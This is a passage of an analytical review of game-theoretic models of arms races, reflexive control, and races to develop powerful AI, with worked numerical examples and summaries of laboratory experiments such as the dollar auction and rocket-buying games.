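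Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is a general test for when everyone arms. It requires that, for every cost c, the share of types with costs up to c, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, be at least c. With costs from 0 to 9, the product is 10c/9, so the condition holds. The test does not depend on the gain from arming alone. If that gain were 0.1 instead of 1, only about one type in ninety would be aggressive, but everyone would still arm, though only at the 24th order of anticipation.

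The contagion depends on uncertainty about the rival. If both sides knew that costs were nearly always close to 5, types that arm regardless would be so rare that the contagion would stop almost at once. It would also stop if one side's motives became known. If everyone knew that B's cost was 5, B would have to fear only the one in nine types of A that arms regardless, which is too small a risk to make B arm. A knows this, so both can hold back.

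The model's outcome, however, depends on the range of costs that a government attributes to its rival, which no one can measure. Baliga and Sjöström mention the India–Pakistan arms race as a case of escalation fueled by distrust, and both governments have described their own arms as defensive, but that does not show that the multiplier condition held. Baliga and Sjöström also acknowledge that they assume the spiral model, so their results can't settle the dispute between that model and the deterrence model.

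### Talking before arming

Promises not to arm look useless in this model, because every type wants its rival to stay unarmed and would say whatever achieves that. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when the multiplier condition holds, an arms race would still be certain if tough types called themselves hawks and all others called themselves doves. Aggressive types would do better to pose as doves if doing so made the rival less likely to arm.

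They found a less obvious arrangement that does work. Very tough types have the lowest costs, fairly tough types somewhat higher costs, and normal types the highest. The normal and very tough types say "dove", and only the fairly tough types say "hawk".

| Messages | What the two sides do |
|---|---|
| Both say "dove" | Normal types hold back, very tough types arm |
| One says "hawk", the other "dove" | Both arm |
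| Both say "hawk" | Neither arms |

A very tough type says "dove" in the hope of catching a normal type unarmed. A normal type says it because "hawk" would draw it into more arms races. The fairly tough care most about matching their rival's choice, so they say "hawk", which ensures that both sides do the same thing. This leaves only normal and very tough types saying "dove". The contagion had spread from the very tough to the normal types through the fairly tough, so without them a normal type can trust a rival who also says "dove", provided the very tough are rare.

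As the gain from arming alone shrinks toward zero, the chance that neither side arms approaches certainty, but the gain may have to be quite small. In the example with costs from 0 to 9 and a gain of 1, the equations for this arrangement have no solution. With a gain of 0.5, they have a solution in which neither side arms in about 39 percent of pairings, one side arms alone in 32 percent, and both arm in 29 percent. With a gain of 0.1, the figures are 58, 30 and 12 percent, whereas both sides would always arm without talk.

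Talk has no effect if both sides ignore it, which is always another possible equilibrium. It is also useless if striking first is so advantageous that each side would attack even a rival it trusted, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. It cannot fix a faulty warning system of the kind Schelling described. Even when talk works, very tough types sometimes deceive normal ones. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one without intending to keep his word.

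The arrangement also requires both sides to understand that two threats mean peace and that a threat answered by a friendly message means an arms race. Governments would have trouble settling on such a code without discussing it first. The closest example in the paper is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. But the talks came years after the speech, and much else had changed by then. Restraint of the kind Kydd described is easier to interpret, though riskier to offer.

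### Players who reason only a step or two

In the example, contagion reaches everyone after eight orders of anticipation, or 24 if the gain is small, but few people reason that far. In level-k models, a level-0 player does not think strategically, and each higher level chooses the best response to the level below. In a common test, people name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players name 33 and level-2 players name 22. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) reports that these are the two most common answers in experiments, whereas unlimited reasoning would lead everyone to name 0. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels, and the average depth of reasoning is close to 1.5 in most games.

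If governments reasoned only to the second order, a third of the types in the example would arm instead of all of them. But that share depends on what level 0 is assumed to do. The table assumes that a level-0 side ignores its rival, while most studies assume that it chooses at random, as Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018) explain in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*. If it chooses at random, a level-1 side expects its rival to arm with probability one half, and arms if its own cost is at most 5.5. At level 2 the threshold is 6.5, and 72 percent of types arm.

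Other researchers have predicted people's choices better by giving level 0 a simple rule, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome. In the example, the worst outcome is being left behind, so a level-0 side would arm, and so would a side at any higher level. Shallow reasoning is therefore not necessarily safer. It prevents a long chain of inference from turning a small risk into a certainty, but it doesn't help if the reasoning starts from a pessimistic assumption.

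Level-k models have much stronger experimental support than the models of fear described earlier, but that support comes mostly from individuals playing unfamiliar games for small stakes. A government or an AI firm can assign staff to study one rival for years, which might allow deeper reasoning or might just produce a more detailed level-0 guess.

### Phantom rivals and reflexive control

A largely Russian line of research studies what happens when rivals misjudge each other. Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematical psychologist, began this work in the Soviet Union. His *Sketch of Reflexive Game Theory* (1998) presents a theory for predicting the choices people actually make rather than the best ones. Dmitry Novikov and Alexander Chkhartishvili, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, later developed a version closer to ordinary game theory.

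In the reflexive games of Novikov and colleagues, players act on their beliefs about the situation, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. If A is wrong about B, A is in effect playing against an imaginary B, called a phantom agent. This phantom may also be wrong about A, which adds another phantom. In an informational equilibrium, every player, real or phantom, makes its best response to the players it believes it is facing.

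Suppose A and B both have an arming cost of 5 in the earlier example, but A wrongly believes that B's cost is 0.5. The phantom B that A imagines would arm whatever A did, so A arms. The real B knows what A believes and expects A to arm, so it arms too. A sees B arm, as it predicted, and has no reason to revise its belief. Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2005), in *Stability of information equilibrium in reflexive games*, call an equilibrium stable when every participant, real or phantom, observes the result it expected. The equilibrium here is stable even though A's belief is false, because that belief leads B to arm, which seems to confirm it. If B had been unaware of A's suspicion and had not armed, A would have had reason to reconsider.

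A phantom rival can also be more accommodating than the real one. Novikov reviews a series of papers by M. I. Geraskin on firms that decide how much to produce. With two firms and simple assumptions about demand and cost, a firm at the first rank of reflexion expects its rival to cut output by half a unit for every unit it adds. If two identical firms both believe this, neither cuts back. Their total output is 20 percent higher than if each had taken the other's output as fixed, and each earns 28 percent less, while their market shares do not change. At the second rank, output is 29 percent higher and profits are 45 percent lower than in the same baseline. Customers benefit from the lower prices. The dynamic is inflationary even though neither firm is afraid, because each expands in the belief that the other will cut back.

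The evidence for these models mainly shows that they can be applied. *Reflexion and Control Mathematical Models*, a book by Novikov and Chkhartishvili, gives more than 30 examples of possible applications, including advertising, corruption and the stock exchange. In a simulation that Novikov and colleagues describe, a group of moving objects had to get past sensors to reach a target. Slightly more of them succeeded when some could predict the others' movements. Neither the examples nor the simulation shows that real rivals hold the beliefs in the models. Researchers can rarely observe what one rival thinks the other thinks of it, and with enough freedom to choose such beliefs for a model, researchers could explain almost any outcome.

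Reflexive control means giving a rival premises that lead it to make the desired decision on its own. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) quotes Lefebvre's definition, in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another. The Soviet and Russian armed forces have studied the idea since the 1960s. The controlling side first studies its opponent's "filter", meaning the concepts, knowledge and experience a commander uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. It then supplies information that will pass through the filter. The methods that M. D. Ionov, a Russian general, lists include mock installations, the deliberate loss of documents, the publication of a distorted doctrine, and sudden attacks that leave the enemy less time to think. Another officer, S. Leonenko, counted degrees of "reflex" the same way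 as orders of anticipation, and in this theory the side with the higher degree is more likely to win.

Reflexive control differs from the talk in Baliga and Sjöström's model mainly in how the target treats a message. Normal types in their model know that some self-declared doves are lying, and allow for it. In models of reflexive control, as Novikov points out, the target accepts the message without asking why its rival sent it. Such trust is more plausible for a document that a spy seems to have stolen than for a public announcement. A target that suspects manipulation may also discount true information, which makes it harder for an honest rival to reassure it.

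Claims that reflexive control has worked on a large scale are hard to verify. Thomas reports that some Russians see the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s, as a classic case, in which the United States led the Soviet Union to exhaust itself by trying to keep up. A historian would have to show that American officials intended this effect, that Soviet leaders believed the claims about the program, and that the Soviet Union spent substantially more as a result. The Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944 is much better documented, and Novikov cites a model that explains it by the limited depth of the target's reasoning. But the Allies had to mislead Germany only about a single operation, which is much easier than steering a rival's spending for years.

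## Models of research races and of AI races with shared danger

In the models of mutual fear, each side decides once whether to arm. A research race can last for years, and each rival may see how far the other has come and adjust its effort. Economists first modeled such races for patents, where whoever makes the discovery first takes the whole reward.

### Patent races

In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm chooses a single level of investment at the start, so it has to forecast its rivals' spending and cannot respond to their progress. Later models allowed such responses, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985 and 1987) studied how firms can preempt their rivals, become discouraged when they fall behind, or leapfrog the leader.

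An invented example shows how these effects arise. Two firms compete in rounds, and a firm's chance of winning a round equals its share of the two firms' total spending on that round. The first to win a set number of rounds gets a prize of 100. Working backward from the final round gives the equilibrium spending in each position.

| Wins A still needs | Wins B still needs | A spends on the round | B spends on the round |
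|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 2 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

When each firm needs one more win, both spend 25 for an even chance at 100, so the position is worth 25 to each. This explains the third row. If B is one win behind, winning the round only brings it level, which is worth 25. A has 75 at stake, the difference between the prize and a level position. B therefore spends little, and A can spend less too. When B is two wins behind, it has nearly given up. It could still catch up, but it foresees that A would spend heavily as soon as the race was close.

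A laggard that might leapfrog the leader in one jump stays in the race and keeps the leader spending. If B is one win behind, and winning the round gives it an even chance of completing both its remaining steps at once, B's spending rises from 4.7 to 15.2 and A's from 14.1 to 21.3. By the same logic, spending can surge when a laggard draws level, even if neither firm has become more ambitious or more hostile.

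### A race whose winner can cause a disaster

In a patent race, the worst outcome is wasted money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which cutting corners endangers everyone. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

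Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that A's capability is 1.2 and B's is 0.9. If A chooses safety level s, B can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.3. Winning is then worth almost s − 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − e)s, so B gains by undercutting A whenever es is more than 0.3. A anticipates this and lowers its own safety level to 0.3/e, where B no longer gains by undercutting. With e = 1, A wins with a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If A's lead were 1 or more, it could be perfectly safe.

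Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. They assume that a capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
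|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance of capabilities is the safest state in every row. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, two strong teams can also be dangerous if they are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be a hazard. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill counts for little, as the last row shows.

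### What makes haste worse

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck through a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how reliably a lead turns into victory. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and almost always when it is 60. Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to behave more recklessly as a field matures and researchers learn what additional effort will achieve.

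Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the main numerical example, the corner-cutting outweighs the reduced competition only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, public information is safer than private information, because close rivals gain little from undercutting each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues match the model to four historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s, but they chose the cases as illustrations, so the fit does not test the model.

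A race to the bottom doesn't require forecasting. In the model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which researchers have since adapted for experiments with people, players copy whatever has worked for others. Suppose careless development is 1.5 times as fast as careful development but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. If everyone is careless, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often and a fraction 1 − p of them survive, so carelessness is better for the group if 1.5(1 − p) is above 1, or p is below 1/3.

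But a careless player also beats a careful one to the whole prize. Against an even mix of opponents, a careless player wins three times as much of the prize as a careful one, before allowing for speed and setbacks. Carelessness therefore spreads whenever 3 × 1.5(1 − p) is above 1, which means whenever p is below 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, players become careless although all would do better if all were careful, and regulation helps only in this range. These thresholds apply to short races, where the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. In a long race, those earnings matter more and careful players do better. With p at 0.6, careless players dominate a short race but not a long one. At some low risks, players in a long race are more careful than is good for the group.

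The danger also depends on how far behind the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), marked as preliminary, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back until it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on the most powerful version it can build. The danger then falls if it draws level, because it can get the same performance from a safer version. Patent-race models suggest watching for rivals that draw level, but this model suggests that a hostile rival slightly behind can be more dangerous.

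Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can backfire. In one example, both states deploy their most powerful version at once if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent can therefore raise the overall danger. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be using the riskiest version already, and in that case making it safer clearly reduces the danger.

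*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the market. Above a critical market size, firms race to achieve AGI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

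That result resembles the puzzle in Tan's *The Suicide Region*. Investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic. Tan models the race as a preemption game, in which a side that waits may lose its chance to move first.

### Stopping when the rival can see it

In several of these models, each side chooses its safety level once and the race runs to its end. *Racing to Ruin* instead models when rivals will stop. Each of two firms advances its technology by one unit a year until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster at any moment depends on the technology level of the more advanced firm, and a disaster ends all profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over. In the basic version, each firm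 sees immediately when the other stops.

Suppose two firms, A and B, with technology levels a and b, divide a fixed market, so that A's share is e^a/(e^a + e^b). The hazard, or annual rate of disaster, is 0.1 times the higher level, so it is 30 percent at level 3. A small advance by A raises its profit at a proportional rate equal to B's share, and is worthwhile as long as that rate is above the hazard.

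The upper bound comes from an imaginary firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. When the firms are level, this firm expects an advance to raise its profit at a rate of 50 percent. It continues until 0.1t = 0.5, or t = 5. Its belief is wrong throughout, because its rival keeps pace and the firm's share stays at one half.

Real firms need not share this illusion, but they will not go beyond 5 either. If A stops at 5, B sees this and prefers to stop too. A can foresee B's response, so it knows that stopping will end the danger.

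The lower bound comes from the case where the rival never leaves level 0. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm facing such a rival a monopolist. Its gain from a small advance is 1/(e^t + 1), which equals the hazard when t is about 1.6. In a real race, the last firm to stop gains at least this much from a small advance, because each advance is worth more when the rival is more advanced. The leading technology therefore ends up between 1.6 and 5 in every equilibrium.

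If one firm stops early, the other goes somewhat further and gains a larger share.

| First firm stops at | Second firm stops at | Final shares, first and second | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 16%, 84% | 12% |
| 2.4 | 3.2 | 32%, 68% | 39% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 43%, 57% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 50%, 50% | 71% |

If both firms had stayed at 0, each would have had half the market and no danger. By racing to 5, they push the risk they tolerate up to a 71 percent chance of disaster, and each still has half the market. The example makes racing look especially wasteful because the market never grows. If better technology also enlarged the market, some of the advance would be worth the danger.

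The firms may stop well short of 5. Suppose it is known that A will stop first, and that A values future profits almost as much as present ones. B stops when the hazard equals A's share, so if B stops at level x, A ends up with a share of 0.1x. The chance of reaching x without a disaster is e^(−x²/20). A's share multiplied by this chance is highest when x is the square root of 10, or about 3.2, and A can get B to stop there by stopping at 2.4. Each firm would rather stop second and end up with a 68 percent share, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

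### Slow news and doubtful rivals

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage, because its own technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger continues until the rival notices. When detection is slow enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. When detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop. The technology may still pass the upper bound, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average detection delay.

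Fudenberg and Koh derive an exact threshold for a simpler case. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's, the hazard is a constant λ greater than α, and firms discount the future at rate r. Endless racing is then possible only if a firm's stopping becomes known to its rival at a rate below rα/(λ − α + β).

With their values of r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, this rate is one in 15 years, so even an average delay of 14 years would rule out endless racing. The threshold is this low because disaster arrives within a year on average, which makes even a small chance of ending the race in time worth taking. With less patient firms and a lower hazard (r = 0.5, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.6), the average delay has to be below about ten months to rule it out.

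Firms may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. In this part of the model, each firm is rational with some known probability. With the first set of values and an average delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

- If each firm gives its rival less than about a 9 percent chance of being rational, every equilibrium is an endless race, because a firm that stops is too likely to be stopping alone.
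- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may race forever, or they may all stop at once. Neither will stop first, but each will stop at an agreed date if it expects the other to.
- Above about 17 percent, stopping first can pay. At 50 percent, two rational firms have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

These percentages are low for the same reason the first delay threshold was lenient. More importantly, two firms that both want to stop may race to disaster because each doubts that the other will stop.

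Faster news of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help end a race. In one example, firms give each other an 8 percent chance of being rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, stopping together is one possible equilibrium, because waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would mean years of extra danger. If news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, waiting adds little enough danger that each firm prefers it to stopping on the agreed date, and every equilibrium is an endless race. A firm benefits from stopping first and relying on the rival to follow only if news takes less than about 0.6 years.

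### Pacing development to match safety work

Firms can also slow down without stopping for good, as several AI executives proposed in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh model this option in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. Danger exists only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

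Suppose each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.4, each unit of its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of β = 0.2, safety advances at g = 0.5, and firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. The hazard is constant above the threshold, and there are two cutoffs.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 10 percentage points a year. When the hazard is below 10 percent a year, both firms therefore do better by racing, even if they could coordinate perfectly, and pacing is not an equilibrium. The public may still prefer pacing, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

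The second cutoff, (1 − g)α, or 20 percent, comes from the choice facing a leader exactly at the safety threshold while its rival races to catch up. By slowing to the safe speed, the leader gives up 20 points of profit growth a year but avoids the hazard. If the hazard is above 20 percent, slowing is worthwhile even if the rival always races, so always racing cannot be an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

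The next table assumes a hazard of 15 percent, at which both are possible. It shows the value of fixed choices to two firms that start level at the threshold, in multiples of current annual profit, with A's value first.

| | B paces forever | B races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces forever** | 5, 5 | 2.2, 6.7 |
| **A races forever** | 6.7, 2.2 | 4, 4 |

If the firms had to choose once and for all, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But if each sees the other speed up and responds at once, a firm that starts racing gets 4 instead of 6.7, so it prefers to keep pacing. Full transparency turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Both firms racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that paces while its rival races gets only 2.2.

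Keeping new AI models secret weakens this response. In an extension, a new model stays secret for a fixed time and only then earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead before its rival knows, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Pacing can be sustained only if the secret period is shorter than about six months with an 11 percent hazard, or about 3.1 years with a 15 percent hazard. Above 20 percent, pacing can be sustained however long the secret period is. Racing remains an equilibrium even when the secret period is very short.

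Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an evaluator inside the company such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. But the paper assumes that a hidden model is harmless until its release, which is questionable. As evidence that internal and public capabilities differ, it cites a METR report about the risks of using AI agents inside AI companies. If hidden models are dangerous, secret racing also exposes rivals to a hazard they don't know about.

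### Does transparency calm a race or speed it up?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues warn against sharing information about capabilities, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* recommends it. The models disagree partly because teams use information differently in them. In the first, a team learns how close its rival is and then makes a single choice, so nobody can reward restraint or punish a team for abandoning it. The information can only change how tempting it is to cut corners. In the second, the firms keep choosing, and information lets each one respond to the other's choices. The pacing firms also know that they are level, so better monitoring cannot reveal that a rival has nearly caught up.

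News that a rival has stopped can therefore calm a race that news of its progress would speed up. But the same report may contain both. If an evaluator confirms that A is keeping to an agreed pace, B may also learn how far A has come. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much time the firms have to respond and how decisive a small lead would be. The case for openness is stronger in a long race with room for luck, while the warning from *Racing to the Precipice* matters more near the end of a winner-take-all race. An evaluator could try to avoid revealing a firm's progress by confirming only that each firm is within an agreed limit, though none of these models includes such an arrangement.

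Stafford and colleagues add that openness can change the rivals' positions. It may bring two hostile states level, making them less tempted to gamble. But it may also help a laggard that had no chance of winning become capable enough to be reckless, and a state that expects to lose a temporary lead may rush to exploit it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes a bargain in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership brings large rewards, this bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

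These results all describe equilibria, and none of the models estimates how much real firms or states know about each other. If rivals already learn a lot through public releases, espionage or staff who change jobs, an official reporting scheme might add little information about capabilities but make promises of restraint much easier to check.

### More rivals, disputed danger and slower safety work

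Fudenberg and Koh's models have two players. Their argument for the upper bound extends to more, since each firm that stops can count on the remaining ones to follow, but the bound can change. If n firms divide the market in the earlier example, a tied firm gains at a rate of 1 − 1/n from a small advance. With five firms instead of two, the bound rises from 5 to 8, and the chance of disaster on the way there rises from 71 to 96 percent. Trust also becomes harder, because a firm that is 90 percent sure of each of its four rivals is only 66 percent sure of all four if their types are independent.

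Adding rivals can lower the danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is weak and therefore reckless. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

Assuming that rivals know the hazard and agree on it is a stronger assumption for AI. Suppose B accepts the hazard estimate from the earlier example, but A thinks the hazard is half as large. If B stops at 5, A goes on to about 5.9. B can no longer end the race by stopping, even if it can see everything A does, so the least worried firm strongly influences how far the technology goes. Agreeing on the evidence of danger may matter as much as agreeing to stop.

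The incentive to advance also depends on whether the danger ends when development stops. In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists after both firms have stopped. Each firm then weighs the gain from a further advance against the danger it adds, rather than the total danger. If the firms in the example discount the future at 10 percent a year, a small advance from a tie is unprofitable below level 1 but profitable at every level above it, because firms already in great danger have little future profit to lose.

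A lower hazard can also lead firms to go further. Halving the hazard at every level in the original example doubles the upper bound from 5 to 10 and raises the chance of disaster on the way there from 71 to 92 percent. In the equilibrium where a patient firm stops first, the chance stays at 39 percent, because the firms go far enough to offset the whole improvement. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of compensation.

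In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety work lowers both cutoffs and so favors pacing. But the model fixes the speed of safety work, whatever the firms do. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety competes with speed. If racing drew enough staff and computing power away from safety work to cut g from 0.5 to 0.2, the cutoffs in the pacing example would rise to 16 and 32 percent. With a hazard of 15 percent, pacing would then no longer be an equilibrium. Slower development could also slow safety work, if safety researchers needed more capable AI to make progress.

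## Experiments and simulations with people and language models

The models of research races assume that rivals work out each other's best choices before they act. Researchers can test this by paying people to play similar games, and they have recently had language models play some of these games too.

### The dollar auction

In *The Dollar Auction game*, the economist Martin Shubik (1971) described an auction in which bidding tends to escalate. The auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay what they bid. Suppose bids go up in steps of 5 cents and B has just outbid A. A can quit and lose its last bid, or raise its bid by 10 cents and retake the lead.

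| A's last bid | B's last bid | A's result if it quits | A's result if it adds 10 cents and B quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $2.45 | $2.50 | −$2.45 | −$1.55 |

In every row, A ends up 90 cents better off if its raise makes B quit, and 10 cents worse off if B carries on and A then gives up. A raise is therefore worthwhile whenever A sees more than a 10 percent chance that B will quit. The calculation is the same at $2.45 as at 20 cents, because A loses its earlier bids whether it continues or not. This holds even though the bidders together pay more than the prize is worth once both bids pass 50 cents, and even the winner loses money above a dollar.

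B can make the same calculation, so the auction continues as long as each bidder expects the other to give up soon. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's report that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" at parties.

Mutual fear of losing a bid is not enough to explain totals of three to five dollars. If the bidders have unlimited money, there is an equilibrium in which each quits with a probability of 10 percent at every turn, which makes raising and quitting equally good. After an opening bid of 5 cents, they would pay 95 cents in total on average, although about 35 percent of auctions would bring in more than a dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that no equilibrium brings in more than the prize on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. If such totals were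 typical, bidders must have either kept overestimating the chance that the other would quit or not calculated at all.

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, showed that rational bidders with limited money would not bid against each other. If each has $2.50, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should stay silent. The reason becomes clear by working backward from the limit:

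- A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would rather jump to $2.50 and win, losing $1.50, than quit and lose $1.55. Nobody can top $2.50, so a rival has no hope of outlasting a bid of $1.55.
- A bidder at 60 cents would rather jump to $1.55, losing 55 cents, than quit and lose 60.
- A rival who has bid nothing could win only by going to $1.55 itself. That would lose 55 cents, so it does better to stay out.

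The first bidder therefore gains 40 cents, and there is no escalation. But by the same reasoning, the opening bid should be 95 cents if each bidder has $2.85, and 5 cents if each has $2.90. The solution requires each side to know the other's limit to the nickel, and rivals in a technology race don't know each other's limits that precisely. Leininger (1989) confirmed that rational players should not bid against each other in O'Neill's version, but found that escalating bids can be rational in a more general version.

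J. K. Murnighan once auctioned a $20 bill for $54 in a class of seventy people, and reported another auction where the winner paid $2,000. Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016), in *The Dollar Auction Game*, recount these cases and ran a more controlled test with 48 people. Sixteen played alone and the rest in teams of two. Each side faced the same opponent in ten auctions, each for a prize worth one euro. In theory, one side should have bid the minimum and the other nothing. Winners and losers both bid significantly more than that, and most said afterward that they had been trying to limit their losses. But they also learned over time, and in the final rounds people playing alone did nearly as well as the teams, according to the version published in 2019.

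The auction resembles a technology race in that neither side gets its money back. But a losing bid is worth nothing, whereas a data center keeps some of its value for a firm that loses the race.

### Do laggards give up?

In the patent-race models, a firm that falls well behind nearly stops spending. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers version of this idea in the laboratory and found limited support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, as the theory predicts. But players in general did the same, so the tied players may not have been thinking about their rivals at all.

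Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the theory. They varied who started ahead and how far the players had to go. Effort was highest when players were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Players could also benefit from knowledge that spilled over from a rival, and they invested significantly more after a round in which this happened.

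The type of prize may matter as well. In Klein and Schmutzler (2021), *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, when each stage had its own small prize, laggards tried harder than leaders who had made the same initial effort. When there was one large prize that depended on the whole contest, laggards tended to be intimidated instead. A laggard that gives up has to anticipate the leader's response, while one that tries harder after a loss may just be reacting to the loss. People seem to do both, so a forecast of how an AI firm will respond to falling behind cannot simply assume that the firm will follow the equilibrium strategy.

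### Buying rockets

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, studied an arms race in which nobody could profit from an attack. In the experiment, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in fixed pairs for 13 rounds, each earning between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 a round from lotteries. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player could buy one "rocket" for AU$1.

In any round, a player could pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all its lottery earnings so far and 90 percent of its later ones, and could never strike back. If the striker had fewer, only the striker was destroyed, and if they had the same number, both were. The instructions used neutral words such as "token" and "deactivate". Since a strike costs money and earns none, players who care only about money should never strike. If they also expect their rivals never to strike,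 they have no reason to buy rockets.

The players bought a lot of them. The table shows the four versions of the game, with average spending per player in Australian dollars.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Spending on rockets | Spending in pairs without a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arsenals visible | 29 | 45% | 7.22 | 10.38 |
| Rival's arsenal hidden | 29 | 10% | 7.60 | 7.96 |
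| Visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | 2.43 | 3.17 |
| The same head start, with trade | 26 | 27% | 3.27 | 3.63 |

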